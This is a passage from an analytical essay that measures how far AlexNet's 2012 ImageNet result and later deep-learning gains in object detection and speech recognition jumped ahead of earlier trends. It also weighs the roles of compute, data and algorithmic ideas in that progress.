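No single item comes close to explaining the 9.8-point lead. The five effects with a top-5 figure add up to 5.8 points, so a network without any of them might still have won, although such effects rarely add up exactly. There is no measurement of what the rectified units, the random crops and dropout each contributed to the final score, but these three were probably among the most important choices. The team could not have experimented with networks this large without rectified units, and it would have had to use much smaller ones without the crops. The network overfitted badly without dropout.

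### The size of the lead

The team reached 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%. The comparison with the other teams is still fair, because the runner-up also averaged several classifiers and the 2010 NEC entry averaged six. Popular accounts often give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but the entry with that result included two networks also trained on the rest of ImageNet, about 15 million photographs, so part of its lead came from extra data.

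The random choice of test photographs cannot explain the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the test photographs and recalculated the error rates. The 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

In ImageNet's comparison of the two entries, AlexNet also led in nearly all categories, including by 52 points for weasels and 39 for Great Danes. The runner-up did better in some, such as fountains, but by no more than six points. On a separate collection of 8.9 million photographs in 10,184 categories, a slightly deeper version of AlexNet cut the top-5 error by 33%, from 60.9% to 40.9%.

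Deep learning's success was much clearer in image recognition than in speech recognition. All teams in the contest had the same training photographs, so they competed under nearly the same conditions, and AlexNet's rivals included the best systems in the field. AlexNet's error rate was more than a third lower than both the 2011 record and that of its strongest rival in 2012.

### How many years ahead

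AI Impacts took the winning errors of the three years and calculated the size of the jump on three scales.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Log error (base 2) | −1.83 | −1.95 | −2.61 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

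The gain of 9.4 points on the first scale would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year. It took one year, so the jump equals 2.9 years of extra progress. AI Impacts rounds the three results to three, four and six years.

The earlier pace in this calculation is the difference between only two numbers. For an entry with an error near 26%, the 99.9% interval is about half a percentage point either way. If the 2011 winner's error had been half a point lower or higher, the jump would have changed as follows.

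| Scale | 2011 error 25.3% | 2011 error 25.8% | 2011 error 26.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| Log error | 3.0 years | 4.1 years | 5.8 years |
| Images per mistake | 4.3 years | 5.7 years | 8.0 years |

Raising the 2011 winner's error rate from half a point below its actual value to half a point above it nearly doubles the result in the table. If the rate had been 26.6%, the jump would have reached AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on the third scale.

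Changes in the categories are a larger source of error than chance. A single AlexNet network had an error rate of 17.0% on the 2010 photographs and 18.2% on the 2012 ones, so the later test was probably about a percentage point harder. Krizhevsky and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing methods on the 2010 photographs alone. The lowest error rate was 28.2% at the time of the 2010 contest, 25.7% with a Fisher-vector method published in 2011, and 17.0% with one AlexNet network. The same arithmetic gives jumps of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years, slightly smaller than those AI Impacts found.

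An equally reasonable choice is to measure the earlier trend from the best entries with hand-designed features in 2010 and 2012, which gives much larger jumps. Their error rate fell from 28.2% to 26.2%, or one point a year. At that pace, hand-designed features would have needed almost ten years to close the 9.8-point gap to AlexNet. The estimate is about 13 years if progress is measured by log error, and about 17 if it is measured by images per mistake. Progress was slow partly because the 2012 photographs were harder. Subtracting 1.2 points from both 2012 error rates to allow for this reduces the three estimates to roughly 6, 8 and 11 years.

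The contest's own results are therefore compatible with a jump of anything from two years to well over ten. AI Impacts is right that AlexNet does not pass its threshold under its rules, but the margin is well within the uncertainty. The first two years of a new contest may also be a poor guide to the field's usual pace, because teams are still learning how to handle the data. The Xerox team cut its error rate from 33.6% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. The Tokyo laboratory cut its rate from 36.0% in 2011 to 26.2% in 2012, a drop as large as AlexNet's lead, but this only brought it level with the other teams. If early progress was unusually fast for this reason, the calculation understates AlexNet's jump.

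### Object detection after a plateau

In object detection, a program has to find every object of a given category in a photograph and draw a box around each one. The Pascal VOC benchmark scored programs by mean average precision. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The program ranked its boxes by confidence, and its average precision for a category was high if it found most of the objects before it started making mistakes. The final score was the mean over the 20 categories.

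The leading method was the deformable part model. It described a car, for instance, with one template for the whole car and several for parts such as wheels and windows, which could shift slightly relative to each other. The templates used hand-designed features that recorded the directions of edges. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) reports that this method won the detection contests of 2007, 2008 and 2009, and describes a plateau after 2010. Girshick and colleagues likewise write that the gains from 2010 to 2012 were small and came mostly from combining existing methods.

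Researchers at the ImageNet workshop in 2012 argued about whether AlexNet's result would carry over to object detection. A network that labels whole photographs does not locate the objects in them, and Pascal VOC had far too few photographs to train a large network. Girshick and colleagues solved both problems with R-CNN, a program they published in November 2013. An existing algorithm first proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. R-CNN squeezes or stretches each region to the network's input size and feeds it into a copy of AlexNet already trained to label ImageNet's photographs. A linear classifier then uses the network's output to label the region as a car, a dog or nothing of interest.

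On the 2010 Pascal VOC photographs, R-CNN scored 53.7%, compared with 40.4% for SegDPM, the best earlier program, and 33.4% for the deformable part model. Zou and colleagues describe a rise from 33.7% to 58.5% on the 2007 photographs, but they compare R-CNN with the part model rather than the best earlier program. *Do More Dropouts in Pool5 Feature Maps for Better Object Detection* (2014) lists Regionlets at 41.7% on the same photographs. R-CNN therefore gained about 17 points over the previous best, compared with about 25 over the part model.

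Girshick and colleagues compare R-CNN with an older program that used the same proposed regions but hand-designed features. The older program scored 35.1% on the 2010 photographs, 18.6 points below R-CNN. This difference measures the network and the extra data together, because R-CNN was also trained on over a million ImageNet photographs that the older program did not use. The ability to use such data was one of the network's main advantages. Before the network was trained further on Pascal VOC's own photographs, its features gave a score of 46.2% on the 2007 set, already above Regionlets. The further training added eight points.

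Deep networks did not always succeed at detection. At about the same time, another group used a deep network to predict box positions directly, and it scored 30.5% on the 2007 photographs, lower than the part model.

A jump's size in years is the gain in points divided by the earlier yearly pace, so the same gain counts as more years after a plateau. R-CNN gained 13.3 points over SegDPM, which had come out earlier the same year. That would be a ten-year jump only if the earlier pace was below about 1.3 points a year. If the seven points between the part model and SegDPM took three years, the pace was 2.3 points a year and R-CNN was between five and six years ahead. So the detection result, too, is large but does not clearly pass AI Impacts' threshold. It is useful as evidence because it shows that AlexNet's advantage carried over to different photographs and a harder task, on a benchmark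 that many groups had worked on for years.

### Handwriting and traffic signs

Deep networks won smaller image contests before AlexNet. In 2011, a program from a Swiss laboratory in Lugano won a contest on German traffic signs. It identified 99.46% of the images correctly, according to the New York Times article *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012). The best of 32 human participants scored 99.22%, and their average was 98.84%.

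*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) collected the group's results in February 2012, months before AlexNet's win. The group ran convolutional networks on graphics cards, trained them on shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of the training images, and averaged the outputs of several networks. AlexNet also used all three techniques. The group's traffic-sign program consisted of 25 networks, took 37 hours to train on four cards and made a third as many errors as the second-best program. The claim that it beat people "by a factor of two" refers to the average human participant, and it made about 30% fewer errors than the best one.

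The same approach cut errors on other benchmarks by amounts close to AlexNet's. On scanned Chinese handwriting with 3,755 characters, the error rate fell by 35%, from 10.0% to 6.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, it fell by 39%, from 18.5% to 11.2%. Older methods for the Chinese characters first extracted features designed by people, while the network worked directly on the pixels. Without graphics cards, training on the characters would have taken more than a year.

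MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has one of the longest records of any image benchmark. The best error rate in Cireşan and colleagues' list of earlier results was 0.40% in 2003 and 0.35% in 2010. It then fell to 0.27% in 2011 and 0.23% in 2012, close to the human error rate of roughly 0.2%. At the average rate of progress from 2003 to 2010, the 2011 improvement would have taken 11 years, or nearly 14 if progress is measured on log error. It took one year, so the jump was about 10 or 13 years of progress, which would pass AI Impacts' threshold.

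This jump is weak evidence of a sudden improvement. On a test set of 10,000 digits, the number of misread digits fell only from 35 to 27, which could easily be luck. The programs in the list were also all neural networks, including the one from 2003, so the MNIST results don't show the effect of switching from hand-designed features to learned ones. At most, they show what larger networks and faster training added. The long record of results helps little because the benchmark was almost saturated.

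### "Very rare indeed"

In November 2012, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, told Markoff that the kind of jump in accuracy then seen in deep-learning systems was "very rare indeed". AI Impacts found that the most famous of these jumps represented less than ten years of progress. LeCun and AI Impacts used different standards, so their judgements conflict less than they seem to.

LeCun was speaking of several results at once. Markoff's article also covers Microsoft's speech recogniser, the traffic signs and a contest to find promising drug molecules, which Hinton's students won after entering at the last minute and without special knowledge of the chemistry. Another example was a Google network that learned from 14 million pictures and named the object correctly in 15.8% of cases, choosing from about 20,000 possible answers, which was 70% better than the previous best. It is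 unusual for one method to bring large gains in so many unrelated tasks within about two years, even if no single gain is enormous, and a calculation on one benchmark does not measure that breadth.

He was probably also comparing the gains with what researchers in these fields were used to. The Oxford and Tokyo teams had each gained less than a point from their refinements, and the record had improved by 2.4 points the year before, so a gain of 9.4 points in one year was exceptional. AI Impacts instead measures gains against the old trend. On ImageNet that trend was so steep that even a perfect program in 2012 would have failed the ten-year test on the raw scale, at 9.8 years. To pass, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of 9.7% if progress is measured by log error, or 13.3% if it is measured by images per mistake.

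Many people in computer vision also had not expected a neural network to win. Most researchers believed that vision systems needed careful design by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and others because its use of neural networks supposedly gave no insight into how to design such a system. Those who had followed the results from Lugano had more reason to expect the win, because networks trained on graphics cards had already beaten the older methods on small images. It was still unclear whether they would also work on large photographs with 1,000 possible labels.

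## What followed the two jumps

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won, to 2.25% in 2017. If progress had returned to its pace before AlexNet, the 2017 rate would have been about 10.5%, so image recognition kept improving faster after its jump than before it. Speech recognition also improved quickly after 2011, but much of that improvement probably made up for slow progress in earlier years.

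### ImageNet from 2012 to 2017

The table gives each winner's top-5 error and the pace of progress, measured in halvings of the error per year. At a pace of 0.5, the error halves in two years. Russakovsky and colleagues list the results up to 2014, and a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives those for 2015 and 2017.

| Year | Winning error | Halvings per year since the previous row |
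|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 0.48 |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 0.82 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 0.90 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.33 |

From 2012 to 2017 the average pace was 0.57 halvings a year, more than four times the pace from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet's gain of 0.65 halvings in 2012 does not stand out, since the winners of 2014 and 2015 both improved by more. One year at the new pace would account for all but 0.08 halvings of AlexNet's gain, and those 0.08 halvings equal less than two months of progress at that pace. So 2012 looks like the first year of a faster trend, with hardly any additional one-time jump. Results were about four years ahead of the old trend in 2012 and about 21 years ahead by 2017.

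The old trend is based on a single interval between two contests, but the change of pace would disappear only if the 2010 winner's error rate had been about 38% instead of 28.2%. Chance and the yearly changes in the categories are much too small to explain a gap of ten points, because the 2012 photographs were only about one point harder than those of 2010.

The contest also attracted more teams, and with more entries the best one is likely to be better. It had 21 teams in its first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. But the faster pace does not depend on one lucky winner, because the 2014 runner-up's error rate of 7.3% still works out to 0.58 halvings a year since AlexNet.

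In percentage points, the gains were smaller after 2012, but on log error progress slowed only after 2015. AlexNet gained 9.4 points, the next three winners gained 4.7, 5.1 and 3.1, and the contest's last two years added only 1.3 together. The claim that image recognition was slowing down, which its author withdrew in 2017, rested on shrinking gains like these. After 2014 nobody could have repeated AlexNet's gain, because the whole remaining error was 6.7%.

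The contest's other tasks followed different patterns. In localisation, a program must also draw a box around the object it names. The lowest error rate fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2% in 2012, when AlexNet's team won this task too, and to 25.3% in 2014. It fell by 0.31 halvings in 2012 and by an average of 0.22 halvings a year over the next two years, so the 2012 step was larger than the average yearly progress that followed. It can't be compared with an earlier trend because the task was new in 2011 and had only two entrants.

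The contest added object detection in 2013, and the best mean average precision rose from 22.6% that year to 43.9% in 2014. The 2014 winner had more training photographs, but Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that each source of extra data added only one to four points. They credit most of the rise to better methods. A team from Amsterdam, for example, gained almost six points in a year using the same training data.

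### How quickly competitors switched

In 2012, AlexNet's team was the only one of six to rely on a deep network. A year later the vast majority of entries used one, and several named the AlexNet paper as their main reference. Nine of the 18 teams that entered the labelling task in 2013 beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. Oxford's team had an error rate of 27.0% with hand-designed features in 2012, then reached 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014.

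The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots the entries and says that new techniques rarely take over within a year. The switch took longer in object detection. The 2013 winner still used hand-designed colour features to search for objects, and used a deep network only to rescore its detections. In 2014, the best team that used only the contest's own data built on R-CNN.

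Speech laboratories took about two years to rebuild their best systems around deep networks. They had less reason to hurry than image-recognition teams, because the first networks had only matched their existing systems. In image recognition, the old method was ten points behind, and a team that kept it had no chance of winning a competition.

The quick switch may also help explain why progress stayed fast. From 2013, dozens of teams were improving the same kind of program, so each could build on what the others had found the year before.

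### Switchboard from 2011 to 2021

Speech researchers continued to use the Switchboard calls from the 2000 evaluation as their standard benchmark. The best deep network in Microsoft's 2011 experiments had reached 15.5% on them.

| Date | Laboratory | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Microsoft | 15.5% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
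| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% |

*The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported the first Microsoft result of 2016, and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2017 result. Errors fell by about 17% a year from 2011 to 2017, but by only about 4% a year from 2017 to 2021. Before deep networks, they had fallen by about 15% a year in the late 1990s and 6% a year from 2000 to 2004. Progress from 2011 to 2017 was therefore much faster than in the early 2000s, but hardly faster than in the late 1990s.

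IBM's 2017 paper *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* also tested networks on calls from NIST's 2002 to 2004 evaluations, which nobody had used for more than a decade. This was partly to check that years of testing on the same Switchboard calls had not made progress look better than it was. Improvements that cut a network's errors on the Switchboard calls by 10%, from 8.0% to 7.2%, cut them by a similar amount, between 8% and 12%, on the calls from the 2002 to 2004 evaluations.

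On the 2004 calls, the improved network had an error rate of 10.1%, compared with 15.2% for IBM's winning system of 2004. The network was only one part of IBM's full 2017 system, which lowered the Switchboard rate further, from 7.2% to 5.5%. The same proportional gain on the 2004 calls would have given about 7.7%. If errors had kept falling at the pace of 2000 to 2004, they would have reached about 7% by 2017. By this estimate, speech recognition in 2017 was roughly where the old trend would have put it. Progress had probably been slow between 2004 and 2011, and deep networks then let the field catch up.

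The estimate is as rough as the 2000 to 2004 pace it is based on, but it is a reason not to treat the steep fall after 2011 as the start of a permanently faster pace.

Progress in these years came from several advances, none of which dominated. In Microsoft's 2016 tests, a plain network of the 2011 type, with up-to-date training and speaker adaptation, got 10.2% of the words wrong. Convolutional networks, the type that had won on ImageNet, reduced this to 8.5%. The researchers then replaced much of the old language model with neural networks and combined the outputs of several recognisers. The individual recognisers had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7%, and the combination had 5.8%.

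Training data also grew, from 309 hours of speech in 2011 to about 2,000 in the systems of 2016 and 2017, but the low error rates did not depend on this growth. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported an error rate of 5.0% with the 300-hour collection. That is slightly lower than the rate of Microsoft's 2017 system, which used more than six times as much speech, and about a third of the rate of the 2011 network, which used practically the same amount.

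### Comparisons with people

In October 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016) reported that Microsoft's system had become as accurate as professional transcribers. The researchers had added the test calls to a transcription company's weekly work without telling it about the experiment. One person typed each segment and a second corrected it. The test included calls from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

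IBM's researchers doubted the human figures and commissioned their own. Three transcribers, chosen by the company for their past work, each transcribed the calls, and a fourth checked the results. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) estimate that this process involved 12 to 18 passes through the recordings, counting repeated listening.

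| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The two laboratories largely agree about Switchboard. IBM's figure is for the transcriber who did best on the test itself, so it somewhat overstates human accuracy. Before the checks, the three transcribers had error rates between 5.3% and 6.1%, a range that includes the error rates of both laboratories' machines.

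The disagreement is serious on CallHome. Even IBM's weakest transcriber, with an error rate of 8.7% before the checks, was clearly better than either machine. Microsoft's transcribers worked from short, separate segments of the calls, as the machine did, while IBM's could listen to the whole conversation. This probably explains much of the gap, because relatives mention names and events that make sense only in context. Microsoft therefore showed parity only under the machine's working conditions, which are not those in which people transcribe best.

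When machines caught up with people on Switchboard depends on which figure is used for the human error rate. Microsoft's figure of 5.9% puts it in October 2016, and IBM's 5.1% puts it in August 2017. An older, widely cited figure of 4% would put it after 2021, but its only source is a personal communication. The machine error rate fell only a little at each step, so none of these dates marks a break in the trend.

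IBM suspected that the machines had an unfair advantage on Switchboard, because most of the test speakers also appear in the training speech. Stolcke and Droppo examined the results for the four who do not. Microsoft's system did worse on them, with 7.5% errors instead of 5.9%, but so did the human transcribers, with 7.7% instead of 6.0%. The transcribers had not trained on any of the speakers' voices, so these four were probably harder to understand. With so few speakers, a small advantage could still have gone unnoticed.

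The two researchers also set up a game at a conference in 2017. Visitors, mostly with some background in speech processing, saw the correct text of an utterance with two transcripts, one by a human and one by a machine, and had to pick the human one. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, not significantly better than guessing. The most obvious difference between the transcripts was that the machine often mistook "uh", which a speaker uses to keep talking, for "uh-huh", which signals that the other person should go on.

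In image recognition, the evidence for the comparison with people is even weaker. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, against 5.1% for a person. The human figure came from one annotator, who had practised on the contest's photographs and then labelled 1,500 test images. With a sample of that size, the figure is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so the network's lead of 0.16 points is too small to show that it was better. The annotator typically erred by confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or by forgetting that a suitable category existed. The paper warns that its result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

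### Why the two series ended

By 2021, a large part of the errors counted against speech recognisers on Switchboard came from the official transcripts and the scoring rules. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to check the transcripts against the recordings. Most of the corrections concerned contractions, because the script that prepared the transcripts had turned every "I'm" into "I am". The researchers also changed the scoring so that, for example, a recogniser would not lose points for leaving out "uh-huh".

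With both changes, the error rate of IBM's record system fell from 4.6% to 2.3%, so half of its apparent errors had come from the original transcripts and the scoring rules. (The starting figure is slightly above the published 4.3% because the scoring files differ.) Correcting the transcripts alone lowered the error rates of all six systems compared by 1.7 to 2.4 points. Spurious errors on that scale mattered little in 2011, when the best network had an error rate of 15.5%, but a great deal at 5%. They also made late progress look slower than it was. If they accounted for 1.7 points of the recorded error rate in both 2017 and 2021, real errors fell by about 6% a year over that period rather than the recorded 4%. That would still be much slower than before 2017.

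The corrections also changed the comparison with people. Two human transcription services that marked who was speaking had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, close to the best commercial program's 4.5% and well above the rate of IBM's research system. IBM's system had received calls already cut into utterances, while commercial programs normally have to cut them up themselves. But using pre-cut calls lowered the commercial programs' error rates by at most 1.3 points, less than the two-point gap between IBM's system and the better human service.

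ImageNet's labelling contest stopped after 2017 because the winning error had become very low. Three years earlier, Russakovsky and colleagues had called the benchmark "far from saturated". They took the best result in each category from any entry up to 2014 and found that 121 of the 1,000 categories had perfect scores, but the hardest had only 59%. Many of the difficult categories were shiny or transparent objects, such as hooks and water bottles.

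Wrong labels probably contributed little to the slowdown in ImageNet's last two years. The organisers had checked the labels and estimated that about 0.3% of the photographs were mislabelled. Subtracting 0.3 percentage points from the error rates of 2015 and 2017 raises the pace of improvement between those years only from 0.33 to 0.38 halvings of the error rate a year. Photographs that show several objects caused more errors. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 24% of the 2014 winner's mistakes to them, and 16% of the human annotator's.

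The programs were also less accurate on new photographs than on the official ones. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But programs that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin, so the progress since AlexNet was real, although the final error rates were too optimistic. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the programs coped badly with the difference.

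### Machine vision in 2026

By 2026, researchers were testing vision mostly by giving language models pictures and asking questions about them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, some with pictures and some with text alone. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer four similar questions correctly on every one of several tries.

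Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text. The researchers deliberately looked for weak spots, building the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in May or June 2026, so the 73% does not measure how often models misread ordinary pictures. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the questions in the six months before their release.

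Other new benchmarks point to the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions that ordinary people can reliably answer by looking, found consistent failures in tasks ranging from reading text to following objects. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more books would fit. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space.

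These failures are consistent with the fast progress on ImageNet, where a program only had to name an object and could guess five times. But they limit what we can conclude about machine vision as a whole from the faster pace after 2012, because the new questions test skills that ImageNet never measured, such as counting and judging space. There are also no results on these questions from 2012 or 2017, so we can't use them to extend the trend.

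## Why the jumps happened and what that implies for more of them

A simple explanation of the jumps in speech and image recognition is that the ingredients of deep learning already existed, but few groups had combined them. Neural networks were decades old, graphics processors had become powerful, and large sets of labelled examples were available. The first groups to use all three together gained several years of progress at once. The evidence mostly supports the part of this explanation about computing power, but new ideas also produced a large part of the gain.

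### Computing power

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone models published since 1952. The compute of a typical model doubled every 21 months until about 2010, roughly the pace at which computer chips improved, and about every six months after that. The trend has no visible step around 2010, so growth sped up but compute did not jump. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, Sevilla explains that before 2010 researchers were getting better computers without spending more on training, and that they then began to spend more as well.

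Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that training AlexNet took about 470 quadrillion operations. If training compute had followed its trend up to 2009, a typical milestone model in September 2012 would have used about 800 times less. Including models from 2010 and 2011 in the trend reduces the gap to about 110 times. At the old pace, training compute would have taken another 11 to 17 years to reach AlexNet's level.

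AlexNet stands out much less against the faster trend after 2010. It used 6 to 12 times as much compute as that trend gives for September 2012, or about one to two years of growth. Other groups had already moved in the same direction. Sevilla and colleagues list convolutional networks trained on graphics processors in 2006, a network with 100 million parameters in 2009, and networks about as deep as AlexNet from 2010.

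AlexNet did not depend on hardware that had only just become available. A close predecessor, the Lugano laboratory's 2011 traffic-sign program, trained for 37 hours on four graphics cards, or 148 card-hours. A single AlexNet network, which would have won the ImageNet contest on its own, took between 240 and 288 card-hours, though the cards may not have been equally fast.

Researchers' models had therefore kept pace with decades of better chips. The untapped resources were graphics cards, which few groups used for training, and larger budgets. Sevilla names AlexNet, released in 2012, among the achievements that persuaded people to invest more. That can explain why the fast growth lasted, but not why it began, if it really began in 2010. The estimates barely change when the break is moved to 2012, so the data don't show whether AlexNet or the faster growth came first.

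### Data and ideas

The older programs learned from the labelled data too. The 2004 speech recogniser had more speech available than its networks could easily be trained on, so computing power was the tighter limit. The data made large networks worthwhile, but they can't explain why AlexNet beat rivals trained on the same photographs.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how far better methods could improve a network with the data and compute held fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he rebuilt a 1989 network by LeCun and others for reading handwritten postcodes, then added modern techniques, including dropout and rectified units, both of which AlexNet used. The error rate fell by more than half, a larger cut than AlexNet's 37% lead over its strongest rival. Some of the techniques are newer than AlexNet, so the result overstates what the ideas of 2012 could have done. It still rules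 out the view that people in 2012 merely ran an old method on faster machines. The speech experiments are further evidence against that view, since adding layers cut errors even when the number of adjustable values barely changed.

### Jumps over time and smooth progress in compute

Suppose programs with hand-designed features get 30% of photographs wrong in year 0 and improve by one percentage point a year. A neural network trained with the compute affordable in year 0 would also get 30% wrong, and each doubling of compute would lower its error by four points. Affordable compute doubles every 21 months, but nobody trains a network until year 7. By then compute has doubled four times, so the first network gets 14% wrong, compared with the previous year's record of 24%. The network is nine years ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' formula.

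The jump happened only because nobody trained networks with intermediate amounts of compute. Networks trained with one, two, four, eight and 16 units of compute would have had errors of 30%, 26%, 22%, 18% and 14%, a steady drop of four percentage points with each doubling. If somebody had trained a network every year, networks would have overtaken the older programs early and by a small margin.

The example also shows why this kind of jump requires a slower rival method, since AI Impacts' formula yields no jump when a whole field stands still and then catches up.

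Recent language models seem to improve smoothly with compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores attainable at each level of compute on six benchmarks. They fitted S-shaped curves, so they assumed some of the smoothness.

The case is weaker for 2012, because the smooth line in the example covers only neural networks, and AlexNet's rivals used hand-designed features. It is unknown whether those features could have matched AlexNet with more compute, or how much more they would have needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, believe that AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed for its level of accuracy, but they do not try to calculate the saving. They suggest that advances of this kind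 may be worth a factor of 100 or more. If so, the 2012 advance would also appear as a jump on a compute chart, as long as the chart included the older method.

### Dividing progress between inputs and ideas

Several researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress since AlexNet came from better methods and how much from more compute and data. Hernandez and Brown retrained later image networks and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet, published in 2014, needed 4.3 times fewer. The best saving reached 25-fold by 2018 and 44-fold by 2019, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Better chips would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. The exact saving from better methods is uncertain, because a small change in the training schedule often increased the measured figure by two to four times. But the improvement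 was fairly regular, with no second jump like AlexNet's.

Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model of accuracy instead. The credit each input gets depends on the order in which the changes are added, so they averaged over every possible order. The table gives the resulting shares for three pairs of image networks.

| Older and newer network | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
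| AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet (2012) and ViT-e (2022) | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 (2016) and ViT-e (2022) | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Methods mattered most in the early years, and compute and data became more important later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better methods halved the required compute every nine months, with a range of four to 25 months. They also showed that Hernandez and Brown's method is very sensitive to the target accuracy. It gives a halving time of nearly eight months for a target of 60% correct on the first guess, but less than one month for 88%, because early networks could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute.

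Neither study can explain the 2012 jump, since both start from AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume a constant rate of improvement, and warn that their data are too limited to show whether the rate was constant.

Research on language models has since changed this view. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind that number. They trained small models with and without certain techniques, and most techniques reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate reductions.

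Gundlach and colleagues then found that replacing the LSTM with the Transformer brings larger gains as models grow. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, while the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes the words of a passage together. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers estimate a factor of 77 at the scale of notable models in 2017.

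The estimated total saving at 2023 compute levels is about 3,360-fold. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributes 3.7, and all other techniques contribute 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the better rule account for 88% of the gain. The estimate depends on a bold extrapolation from results on small LSTMs to models with more than 100,000 times as much compute.

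Gundlach and colleagues conclude that methods improve more in bursts than smoothly, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. But these rare changes do not have to produce jumps in performance. When a method's advantage grows with scale, the first small version is only moderately better than its rivals, and the rest of the gain arrives gradually as developers add compute. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas then comes from one old idea that helps more at larger scale.

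This also makes measured rates of progress depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers, each with the same twofold efficiency improvement, becomes 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs but no more efficient from year to year compared with ordinary Transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason why the gains appear mainly at large scale. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because compute was growing so fast. With less compute, they would have had no reason to develop such methods and no way to test them. If so, any division of the gains between ideas and inputs is partly artificial, because the growth in compute prompted some of the ideas.

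The estimates from 2026 also disagree about what counts most.

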